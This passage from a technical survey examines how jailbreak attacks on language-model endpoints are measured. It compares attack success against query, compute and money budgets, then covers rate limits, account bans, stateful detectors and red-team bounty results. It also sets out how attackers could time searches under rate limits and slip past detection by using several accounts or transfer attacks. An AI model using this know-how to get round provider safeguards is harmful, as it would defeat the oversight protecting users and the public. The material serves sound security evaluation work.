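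Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied a method like SABER's to attacks on models behind SAGE. Many requests had never succeeded, so they added a group with a success chance of exactly zero to the Beta distribution. The fitted curve still didn't match the results used to fit it. After 100 attempts, it gave 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, where the measured figure was 67%, and 9% for Gemma 2 9B, where the measured figure was 15%. Among the requests that did succeed, some succeeded on nearly every attempt and others very rarely, and a single Beta distribution doesn't fit such a mixture well. The researchers drew no conclusions about larger budgets. They had used a simpler fitting method than SABER's, so the poor fit shows a weakness of the Beta assumption more than of SABER's estimator.

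Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another. An early version of the same experiment used the same prompt for every attempt at a request, and the target always picked its most likely token, so the 100 attempts were close to one attempt repeated 100 times. Each reply still looked normal. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct replies. A low count can reveal this mistake, but it can also mean that a defence is returning the same refusal every time.

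A larger budget also gives the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every reply their automated judge accepted and removed these false alarms by hand. However, each of those searches had already stopped at the false alarm without using the rest of its budget, so the corrected results could understate the success rate. They attribute the apparent limit on success against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to these early stops.

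Methods like PAIR and TAP use earlier replies to write the next prompt, so their attempts aren't independent. The chance that each attempt succeeds can rise as the attacker model finds a better approach, or fall when it gets stuck in a loop. Researchers can measure how success grows with the number of queries, but the formulas above give little reason to expect the same trend beyond the measured range.

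### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

Papers usually report each attack's success rate at a budget chosen for that attack, which makes the rates hard to compare. In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues gave 11 published attacks the same maximum number of target calls. Every reply from the target counted as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies during an attack's warm-up. Ten replies returned together counted as ten calls. The researchers recorded calls to attacker models separately. Each attack stopped at its first success.

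They also reported the average number of calls to the target per request, counting each failed request as using the full budget. An average over successes alone can make an attack seem to need few calls if it succeeds quickly on a few easy requests and fails on the rest.

On 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported results at only one of these budgets could have ranked either attack first, depending on the budget. The evidence is much stronger for TAP's early lead than for the reversal. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the gap at five calls is about 3.5 times its standard error, while the gap at 100 calls is 1.9 times and could be due to chance.

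The table gives the success rates after 100 calls, with the average number of target calls in brackets. Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

| Target | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% (16.2) | 79.5% (28.5) | 96.0% (27.4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% (10.9) | 74.5% (32.8) | 93.0% (23.0) |
| gpt-oss, smaller model | 58.0% (61.2) | 41.0% (69.5) | 92.0% (37.2) |
| gpt-oss, larger model | 22.5% (85.7) | 30.5% (78.8) | 71.0% (60.9) |
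| GPT-4o | 85.0% (27.5) | 78.5% (29.2) | 54.5% (64.2) |

Best-of-N was far ahead on the gpt-oss models and far behind on GPT-4o, so the ranking depends on the target at least as much as on the budget. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' refusals are so uniform that they give adaptive attacks little useful feedback. This doesn't hinder random changes, which don't depend on the replies. A set of eight handwritten templates, which also ignores the replies, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across the five targets, compared with 70.3% for TAP.

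The researchers set the targets to pick their most likely token, so Best-of-N could rely only on changes to the prompt, without the randomness in replies that Hughes and colleagues had also used. Its 54.5% success rate on GPT-4o is still close to the 50% that they estimated for 100 attempts.

Success rates were lower in a test on newer models with 100 different requests, a budget of 20 calls and a stricter judge. Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests with GPT-5, 2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43%. A budget of 20 calls covers only the very start of the curve, where Best-of-N is weakest, so these figures can't show what it would achieve with 10,000 attempts.

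### What a budget counts

He and colleagues chose target calls as their unit because every attack at an endpoint uses them, anyone can count them, and the attacker can't replace them with more computation elsewhere. But the prompt in a call can be 50 tokens long or 50,000, and the count doesn't include the work that produced it. The researchers note that the count leaves out token use, prices and the labour of writing templates by hand. They also did not test attacks carried out over several turns of conversation.

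Preparation is especially hard to count when an attacker can reuse its result. Suppose a search for a universal jailbreak takes 50,000 target calls, and the finished prompt then needs one call per request. If the attacker uses the prompt for 100 requests, the average is 501 calls per request. The average falls to 1.5 if the prompt is used for 100,000 requests, whether by the attacker alone or by others as well. A table that lists the attack at one call per request counts only the last step and omits nearly all the calls made by the attacker with 100 requests.

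Counting calls to the attacker model captures some of the work that a count of target calls misses. ReNeLLM, one of the 11 attacks, succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of only 3.9 target calls per request. It needed so few because an attacker model rewrote the request and only rewrites that passed a filter went to the target. Against GPT-5, with a limit of 20 target calls, ReNeLLM used an average of 26 attacker-model calls per request and TAP used 45. No attack that relied on an attacker model used the fewest calls of both kinds at every success rate. Counting attacker-model calls still gives a call to a small model on a laptop the same weight as a call to a large commercial one, and the count is zero for handwritten templates, however long they took to write.

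Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, measure the arithmetic that a computer performs and so put different models on one scale. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, added up the operations in the target, including any gradient computations, and those in the attacker model. They fitted the results with

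$$S(B) = a + b\,(1 - e^{-cB})$$

where $B$ is the number of operations and $S$ the result. In this formula, progress slows down and stops at $a + b$, whereas in the power laws above, success keeps growing towards 100%. PAIR used computation more efficiently than GCG, rising faster and levelling off at a higher value.

Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the average score, from 1 to 10, that GPT-5 gives as the judge. An average of 5.5 could mean that half the requests got the most harmful reply and half got a refusal, or that every request got a partly harmful reply. Their limit therefore can't be compared directly with a limit on the fraction of attacks that succeed.

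A FLOP count also doesn't distinguish computation on the attacker's hardware from computation on the provider's. GCG needs gradients, which an endpoint doesn't provide, so its place on the curve doesn't show what an outsider could do with the same amount of computation. Outsiders usually don't know how large a commercial model is, so they can only guess how many operations a call takes.

Attackers probably care most about how much money an attack costs, but this measure also goes out of date fastest. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of Best-of-N with 100 attempts on GPT-4o at $9, but that figure depends on OpenAI's 2024 prices and on the length of the prompts and replies. If a provider halves its prices, every attack becomes cheaper even though the model's security hasn't changed. Reported costs also tend to omit the researchers' time and any hardware they already own.

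Which of two attacks looks more efficient can depend on whether we count target calls, computation or money. Suppose attack A uses 10 target calls and 300 attacker-model calls, and attack B uses 60 target calls and no attacker model. A needs a sixth as many target calls as B. If the two models are the same size and all calls are equally long, B needs about a fifth as much computation as A. At 1 cent per target call, B costs 60 cents. A costs 13 cents if the attacker model runs on the attacker's own computer for 0.01 cents per call, but $3.10 if the attacker model is hosted and also costs 1 cent per call. None of these figures measures how long either attack would take or how likely the provider would be to notice it.

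## Rate limits, prices and account enforcement

An attacker using a remote API has to stay within the account's limits, pay for every query and avoid a ban. Rate and spending limits can delay a search that takes hundreds of thousands of queries, but they hardly affect an attack that takes 20.

### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, how many tokens those requests can contain and how much the customer can spend. The limits apply to a whole organisation or project, so extra API keys within it don't raise them.

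As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, as of 24 November 2026, lists similar tiers, and a customer reaches the lowest paid one by buying $5 of credit. Limits were recently much lower. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed only 50 requests a minute for the entry tier. In early September 2026, OpenAI allowed 500 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra in its entry tier, and on 26 September its *Rate limits* still listed a cap of $100 a month for that tier.

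| Lowest paid tier | Requests per minute | Monthly spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | 50 | $100 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 1,000 to 4,000, depending on the model | $500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 500 | $100 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | 5,000 | $500 |

Anthropic doesn't label its November request limits by tier, so only the order of the tables suggests that the limit of 1,000 to 4,000 requests goes with the $500 cap. New customers may start in an evaluation tier with lower limits.

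Google also limits how fast customers of its Gemini API can spend. As of 27 July 2026, the lowest paid tier allowed $10 of spending in any ten minutes and had a billing cap of $250. Google shows the request limits only in the customer's dashboard. For another of its Gemini services, Google Cloud sets thresholds in tokens per minute and has no separate request limit for each tier.

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, a standard method that lets unused capacity build up to a maximum. Each token here is permission to send a request, not a piece of text. Suppose a bucket holds 50 requests and refills at 50 a minute. A customer who has been idle can send 20 requests at once, but someone who sends 660,000 gains almost nothing from the 50 saved up. Anthropic warns that it may also enforce a limit over shorter periods, for example by treating 60 requests a minute as one a second.

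Anthropic and OpenAI both say they set these limits to prevent abuse and to share capacity among customers. The two purposes conflict to some extent. A company that sorts a million product reviews needs thousands of requests a minute, and a limit low enough to slow down an attacker would also slow down the company.

### Converting queries into time

The time a search takes is the number of queries divided by the rate at which the provider accepts them. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported defeating two deployed safety classifiers using one bit of feedback per query, whether or not it was blocked. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and 800,000 queries and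 $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

| Number of queries | At 50 a minute | At 1,000 a minute | At 5,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 seconds | About 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 2,000 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 660,000 | 9.2 days | 11 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 800,000 | 11.1 days | 13.3 hours | 2.7 hours |

These times assume that the request limit is the only one that matters. If a provider allows $R$ requests, $I$ input tokens and $O$ output tokens a minute, and each query uses $a$ input and $b$ output tokens, the possible rate is

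$$r = \min\left(R,\ \frac{I}{a},\ \frac{O}{b}\right)$$

For example, Anthropic's lowest published limits for its Claude Fable models are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If each query used 1,000 input and 500 output tokens, the output limit would allow only 200 queries a minute, and a search with 660,000 queries would take 55 hours. If the classifier blocked every query before the model wrote anything, the output limit would not apply. The input limit would then allow 500 queries a minute, and the search would take 22 hours.

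If the search finds a universal jailbreak, the limit delays the attacker only once.

### Why 20 calls are hard to slow down

He and colleagues also developed ReCode, an attack that combines simple techniques from earlier ones. It succeeded on 85 of 100 requests with GPT-5, using at most 20 target calls per request. The whole test therefore took at most 2,000 calls. Anthropic's 2025 limit for new customers, 50 calls a minute, would allow that many in 40 minutes. For a single request, the model's speed matters more than the limit. If each reply takes five seconds and the attacker waits for it before sending the next call, 20 calls take 100 seconds, although the limit would allow them in 24.

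To spread 20 calls over a day, a provider would have to allow fewer than one request an hour, and no developer could build a product on that. The comparison with AISI's attack is imperfect because AISI targeted classifiers that guard against biological misuse, while He and colleagues used a general set of harmful requests. A provider can make it much harder than average to get answers to the most dangerous requests, and an attacker then needs a long search, which rate limits do slow down.

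### What the queries cost

AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost $330, or about 0.05 cents per query. That total would fit within the $500 a month that Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows. In October 2025 the entry tier's limit was $100 a month, so an attacker who stayed in that tier would have had to spread the same spending over four calendar months. The spending limit would have delayed the attack longer than the limit of 50 requests a minute.

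Prices vary so much between models that the number of queries alone is a poor guide to an attack's cost. In a price list for ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and a hundredth of those prices for GPT-6 Luna. At these rates, 660,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $6,600 on Astra and $66 on Luna for input alone. An attack with 20 calls, each with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, would cost $1.20 on Astra and about a cent on Luna.

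A monthly spending cap can delay the more expensive search, but customers move to tiers with higher caps by spending more. OpenAI's top standard tier allows $200,000 a month and requires $500 in total credit purchases. The caps therefore protect better against an attacker with little money, or someone who has stolen a small customer's key, than against an organisation with a budget.

### When a flagged query costs more

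Most research on query counts treats all queries as equally expensive. This is unrealistic if the provider bans accounts, because a query that the provider flags brings the account closer to a ban and an ordinary one doesn't. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, use a cost model for image classifiers that takes this into account:

$$\text{total cost} = c\,N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{unflagged}}$$

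where $c$ is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Ordinary searches assume that $c$ is 1. Earlier "stealthy" attacks treat unflagged queries as free, which amounts to an infinite $c$.

Salmani and colleagues illustrate the difference with the social network X, where an account can make up to 2,400 posts a day and, in their example, loses access after ten violations. About half the queries in a standard search are flagged, so an account would last about 20 posts. A stealthy attack can avoid most flags but may need a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a full day's quota also uses up an account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. One flag uses up a tenth of an account and one unflagged post 1/2,400 of an account, so their ratio, $c$, is 240.

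The value of $c$ decides which search is cheapest. Suppose three searches reach the same result with different mixtures of queries.

| Search | Flagged | Unflagged | Cost if $c$ = 1 | Cost if $c$ = 240 | Cost if $c$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,205,000 | 500,005,000 |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 | 290,000 | 100,050,000 |
| Cautious | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1,024,000 | 11,000,000 |

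The fast search is cheapest when $c$ is below about 11, the mixed search when $c$ is between about 11 and 1,060, and the cautious search when $c$ is higher. A ranking of attacks by total queries can therefore be wrong for an endpoint that bans accounts quickly.

The same trade-off appears in the simplest search problem, finding the point on a line where a classifier's answer changes. With 16 equally likely positions, binary search halves the remaining range each time and needs four queries, on average two flagged and two unflagged. Checking the positions in order from the unflagged end needs an average of 0.94 flagged and 7.5 unflagged queries. If each flagged query counts as $c$ unflagged ones, binary search has the lower total at $c = 1$, 4 compared with 8.4, but at $c = 20$ its total is 42 and the slower search's is 26. Salmani and colleagues divide the range unevenly, in a ratio that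 depends on $c$. At $c = 1{,}000$, the total for binary search was about 2.5 times that of their version. For complete attacks on image classifiers, they report improvements of up to 40%.

These savings may not carry over to language models, because an attacker can't change text as gradually as a picture. The model also assigns every flag the same penalty, but if a provider closes an account at the tenth violation, only the tenth flag carries a penalty. An outsider usually doesn't know the rule, so the value of $c$ is a guess.

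### What AISI's $330 leaves out

AISI's attack caused many flags while it ran, and its accounts were exempt from bans. On standard accounts, according to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The $330 is therefore the price of the queries alone. A fuller estimate would be

$$\text{total cost} = Np + \frac{F}{k}A$$

where $N$ is the number of queries, $p$ the price of each, $F$ the number of flags, $k$ the number of flags that triggers a ban and $A$ what a lost account costs the attacker in money and effort. Suppose the provider flagged only 1% of the 660,000 queries, banned accounts after ten flags, and each ban cost the attacker $10. The attacker would lose 660 accounts, and the total would be $6,930, of which the queries make up less than 5%.

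This estimate depends on how fast the provider acts. At 1,000 queries a minute with 1% flagged, an account collects ten flags in one minute. But if staff review flagged accounts the next morning, an 11-hour search that began in the evening may have finished. A one-hour delay lets through 60,000 queries at 1,000 a minute, or 3,000 at 50 a minute. Low rate limits can therefore help even when a search remains practical, because the attacker can learn less before the provider responds.

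Providers also need a way to correct mistaken bans. OpenAI says it may temporarily restrict accounts on its ChatGPT plans. It says it tells users when it does this and restores access if it finds no violation.

### One query at a time, or many together

AISI concludes that defences that examine a single interaction will have difficulty stopping attacks like its own, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries. Many queries together give stronger statistical evidence of an attack than one does. Suppose a classifier marks as borderline 5% of honest queries and 30% of the queries in an attacker's search. Blocking every borderline query would reject one in 20 honest queries and still let through 70% of the attacker's.

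A single borderline query is weak evidence of an attack, but a count over an account's last 100 queries can be much stronger evidence. If the provider investigates at 16 or more borderline queries, an honest account, which averages five, reaches that threshold by chance about once in 27,000 such batches. An account running the search averages 30 and reaches it more than 99.9% of the time.

The calculation doesn't account for differences between honest customers. A company that studies poisons or moderates violent posts might get borderline results on 20% of its queries, and would then reach 16 such results in 87% of batches. The provider would have to know what the company does and judge its account by a different standard.

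The rule also can't detect an attack that stops after 20 queries, of which only about six would be borderline. But an attacker who repeats a 20-query attack on 100 different requests sends up to 2,000 queries, and the account's history includes all of them. Detection depends on an account's total activity, which ASR@B doesn't measure because it sets a budget for each request.

### Stateful detection on image classifiers

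A stateful defence records past queries and uses that record to judge new ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes the usual design.

A 2023 paper describes a defence that compares each new query with a store of earlier ones, and rejects the query or bans the account if the new query's similarity to any earlier one exceeds a set threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers.

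*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector for small images. A neural network turned each image into a vector, so that similar images got similar vectors. The detector raised an alarm when a new image's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours among the account's earlier images was too small. It caught both attacks that estimate a gradient and attacks that follow a decision boundary, because both have to send many nearly identical images.

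| Attack | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries. This is close to the maximum rate, because the detector cleared the account's history after each detection and then needed 50 stored pictures before it could check another. If every detection led to a ban, an attacker would need more than 200 accounts to make one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to hide the similarity between queries, and these still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

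*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared queries from all accounts together, so that switching accounts would not reset an attacker's query history. It stored a fingerprint of each picture, made of hashes, short codes computed from parts of the picture. Nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and the Boundary Attack within 40. It recognised over 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack. The detector by Chen and colleagues recognised under 2%, as expected if it can flag only one query in 51. When Blacklight rejected every query it recognised, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker continued after being detected.

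*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some known attacks get past Blacklight, and that attackers with several accounts can defeat defences that judge each account separately. It also describes boundary detection, which looks for accounts with many queries on which the classifier is almost undecided between two labels. However, an attacker who has reached the boundary may already be close to success.

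### False alarms and stored data

Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would cause a false alarm. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary pictures has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A provider that banned accounts at the first alarm would lose most of its active customers. The researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

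The 0.1% false alarm rate also comes from tests on unrelated pictures in random order. Stills from a security camera are nearly identical for hours, and a similarity detector may flag them as an attack. The 0.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a customer who submits such stills.

Keeping queries also creates a privacy risk, which Chen and colleagues reduced by storing vectors instead of pictures. Blacklight's hashes are designed to be impossible to reverse, and Li and colleagues suggest deleting them every day or two. Hashes of short text passages protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone who can compute them can hash a likely phrase and check whether it is stored. A count of flags per account holds far less private information, but it can't show that two accounts are working on the same prompt.

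Deleting the query history after a day would not hide a search as long as AISI's. Even at 50 queries a minute, an account sends 72,000 queries a day, which is plenty of data for a detector. An account that sent only 20 a day would need about 90 years to send 660,000 queries.

### From pictures to prompts

These detection rates can't simply be applied to language models. Li and colleagues left language to future work, and AISI's statement that standard accounts would probably be banned is an expectation, not a measured detection rate.

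Similarity between queries is a more reliable sign of an attack with images than with text. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, so at least some of the queries must resemble each other. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, so PAIR's attacker model can present the same request as a story in one attempt and as a research question in the next. Searches that change a suffix one token at a time are easier to detect because consecutive prompts are almost identical.

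Prompts from honest users can be almost identical too. A developer who puts the same 900 words of instructions before every 100-word customer message sends thousands of prompts a day that are 90% the same. A detector for text would need to ignore the fixed part and combine the similarity of the rest with other evidence, such as the safety classifier's results. The provider can also see the classifier's exact score when the caller sees only a refusal, so it could look for accounts whose queries have scores clustered just above and below the blocking threshold, much as boundary detection does with pictures.

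A provider can't use its query records to detect a search that an attacker ran elsewhere. Chen and colleagues point out that their method can't detect transfer attacks. The same is true of a jailbreak that someone else found and published. In both cases, the first query the provider could notice may already succeed, and only a check on that interaction can stop it.

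## What attack results show about an endpoint's security

A single reply with working instructions for something dangerous proves that an endpoint has a weakness. Even a thousand refusals are much weaker evidence that it is secure, because another prompt, or the same prompt sent again, might have worked. They show only that the attacks tried failed within a given budget.

### What a failed test rules out

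Suppose a share $q$ of all prompts of some kind would succeed, and a tester draws $n$ of them at random. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester draws 1,000 prompts of one kind at random and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of prompts of that kind work. The calculation covers only that kind of prompt, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who studies the defence and designs an attack to beat it.

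In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes to choose attacks to suit the defence. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. This is called an adaptive evaluation, whereas a static evaluation sends a fixed list of known attack prompts.

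Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. The first follows gradients. The second trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for prompts that score well. The third is a genetic algorithm that uses a language model to change the prompts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks on ten of the defences.

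| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Run a separate detector | Above 90% |
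| PIGuard | Runs a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a standard set of static attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the two defences in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Those figures badly understated how vulnerable the defences were. The human participants beat every defence they attacked. On a subset of cases, they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the genetic search, but the human figure combines the attempts of hundreds of people.

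These rates are not estimates of the risk at a commercial endpoint. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how efficiently. Some of their attacks used gradients. The search against the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which providers normally withhold. The paper is strong evidence that static tests can't establish that a defence is secure, but it doesn't show how many calls to the target an outsider would need.

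### FAR.AI's comparison of commercial models

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran one set of attacks against the endpoints of four leading providers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team built the attacks from 67 common techniques, such as role-play and ways of disguising text, which can be combined in more than a hundred million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500.

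The test covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Two screening rounds kept costs down. In each area, a combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of another 24. Those that passed went on to the area's full set of 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

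| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of each one found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

FAR.AI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300". The full report confirms that both figures were below $300, but they are average costs per universal jailbreak found. Gemini's $278 comes from a search that cost about $5,000 in total.

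Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak in a chosen area, tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker would pay $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. Without the cheap first screening, the cost for Gemini rises to $1,900 to $6,200. These estimates all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

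The ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Even the expert combinations produced none for Grok 4.5 in that area. The full report therefore doesn't support the biology part of the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the report estimates with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This figure depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the models, and the report gives the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology. It is based on the $3/n$ rule above, by which up to 0.3% of the combinations could still be universal jailbreaks after 1,000 failures, or 300,000 in a pool of a hundred million. It also assumes that the attacker draws at random from this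 pool, and an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

FAR.AI left out every attack that searches against the live target and adapts to its replies. This excludes GCG and AISI's one-bit attack, and by the same definition PAIR and TAP. Timm and colleagues give cost as the reason, but note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that passed. The team also didn't test models as agents that use tools, or apply more than one text disguise at a time. The zeros are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI block common ready-made attacks, but little evidence of how well they would resist a persistent search.

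The automated judge may also have missed some successes. When people checked 600 replies, they found that it had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. By the earlier correction formula, a combination would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be measured at about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to pass. These estimates are rough because the judge may miss fewer successes with some attacks than with others. Passing was possible, since the expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

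For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, nobody knows how many successful attacks the judge missed. People checked 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful attacks, which is reassuring about those models but makes it impossible to calculate a miss rate. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the dangerous answers they collected were correct.

### Thousands of hours against one defence

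People have spent much longer testing Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which AISI later defeated. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They needed one jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refused everything would pass this test, so a jailbreak result means little without the refusal rate for honest users.

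One reported attack that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a software error, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. For an attacker, this error was as useful as a failure of the classifier. A successful attack on an endpoint proves that the system as a whole has a weakness, but the attacker may not know which part failed.

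The more widely quoted test is a public demonstration held in February 2025. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

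The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They could see from an automatic grader's results whether each answer was detailed enough, while a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four later systems. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. They called an attack universal if it got answers to all eight.

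| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

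Attacks can fail even when a vulnerability exists, as the zero in the third row shows. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The 569,000 queries within the programme had produced no sign of these jailbreaks.

The production system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so blanket refusal doesn't explain its low vulnerability count. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four systems, which is plausible, but one vulnerability is weak evidence for a comparison. If it were as weak as the first system, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

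### How long experts take

AISI has measured security by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, gave several of these times without naming the models.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes for the older | More than 7 hours for the newer |
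| Different harms, same model | 10 minutes for other harmful content | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Latest models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

By December 2025, the team had found a jailbreak for every model it had tested. Davies credits the longer times mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training, since more capable models were only slightly more robust in a public competition that AISI helped run. This investment would also explain the gap between harms, because companies have concentrated on a few of the most dangerous ones.

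Davies calls the time a rough measure. The team broke the older model in 10 minutes because it already knew a public attack that worked, and someone without that knowledge might have needed days. AISI's 7 hours and the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's demonstration also can't be compared directly, because the first is how long a specialist team took to succeed and the second is the total time spent by 339 people, most of whom failed.

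### Why figures for the same model disagree

A company's report that its model resisted thousands of hours of attacks can be true even if a user finds a jailbreak in ten minutes. The company may have tested requests about biological weapons, while the user asked for something that the company's extra classifiers don't cover.

Results also depend on whether the attacker can continue the conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% for Claude models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single prompts but the lowest rate of all, about 8%, for conversations,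 so the safest model on one test may not be the safest on the other.

A single setting can affect an endpoint's security as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn attack success rate in Cisco's test, 88%, with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on cut the rate roughly in half.

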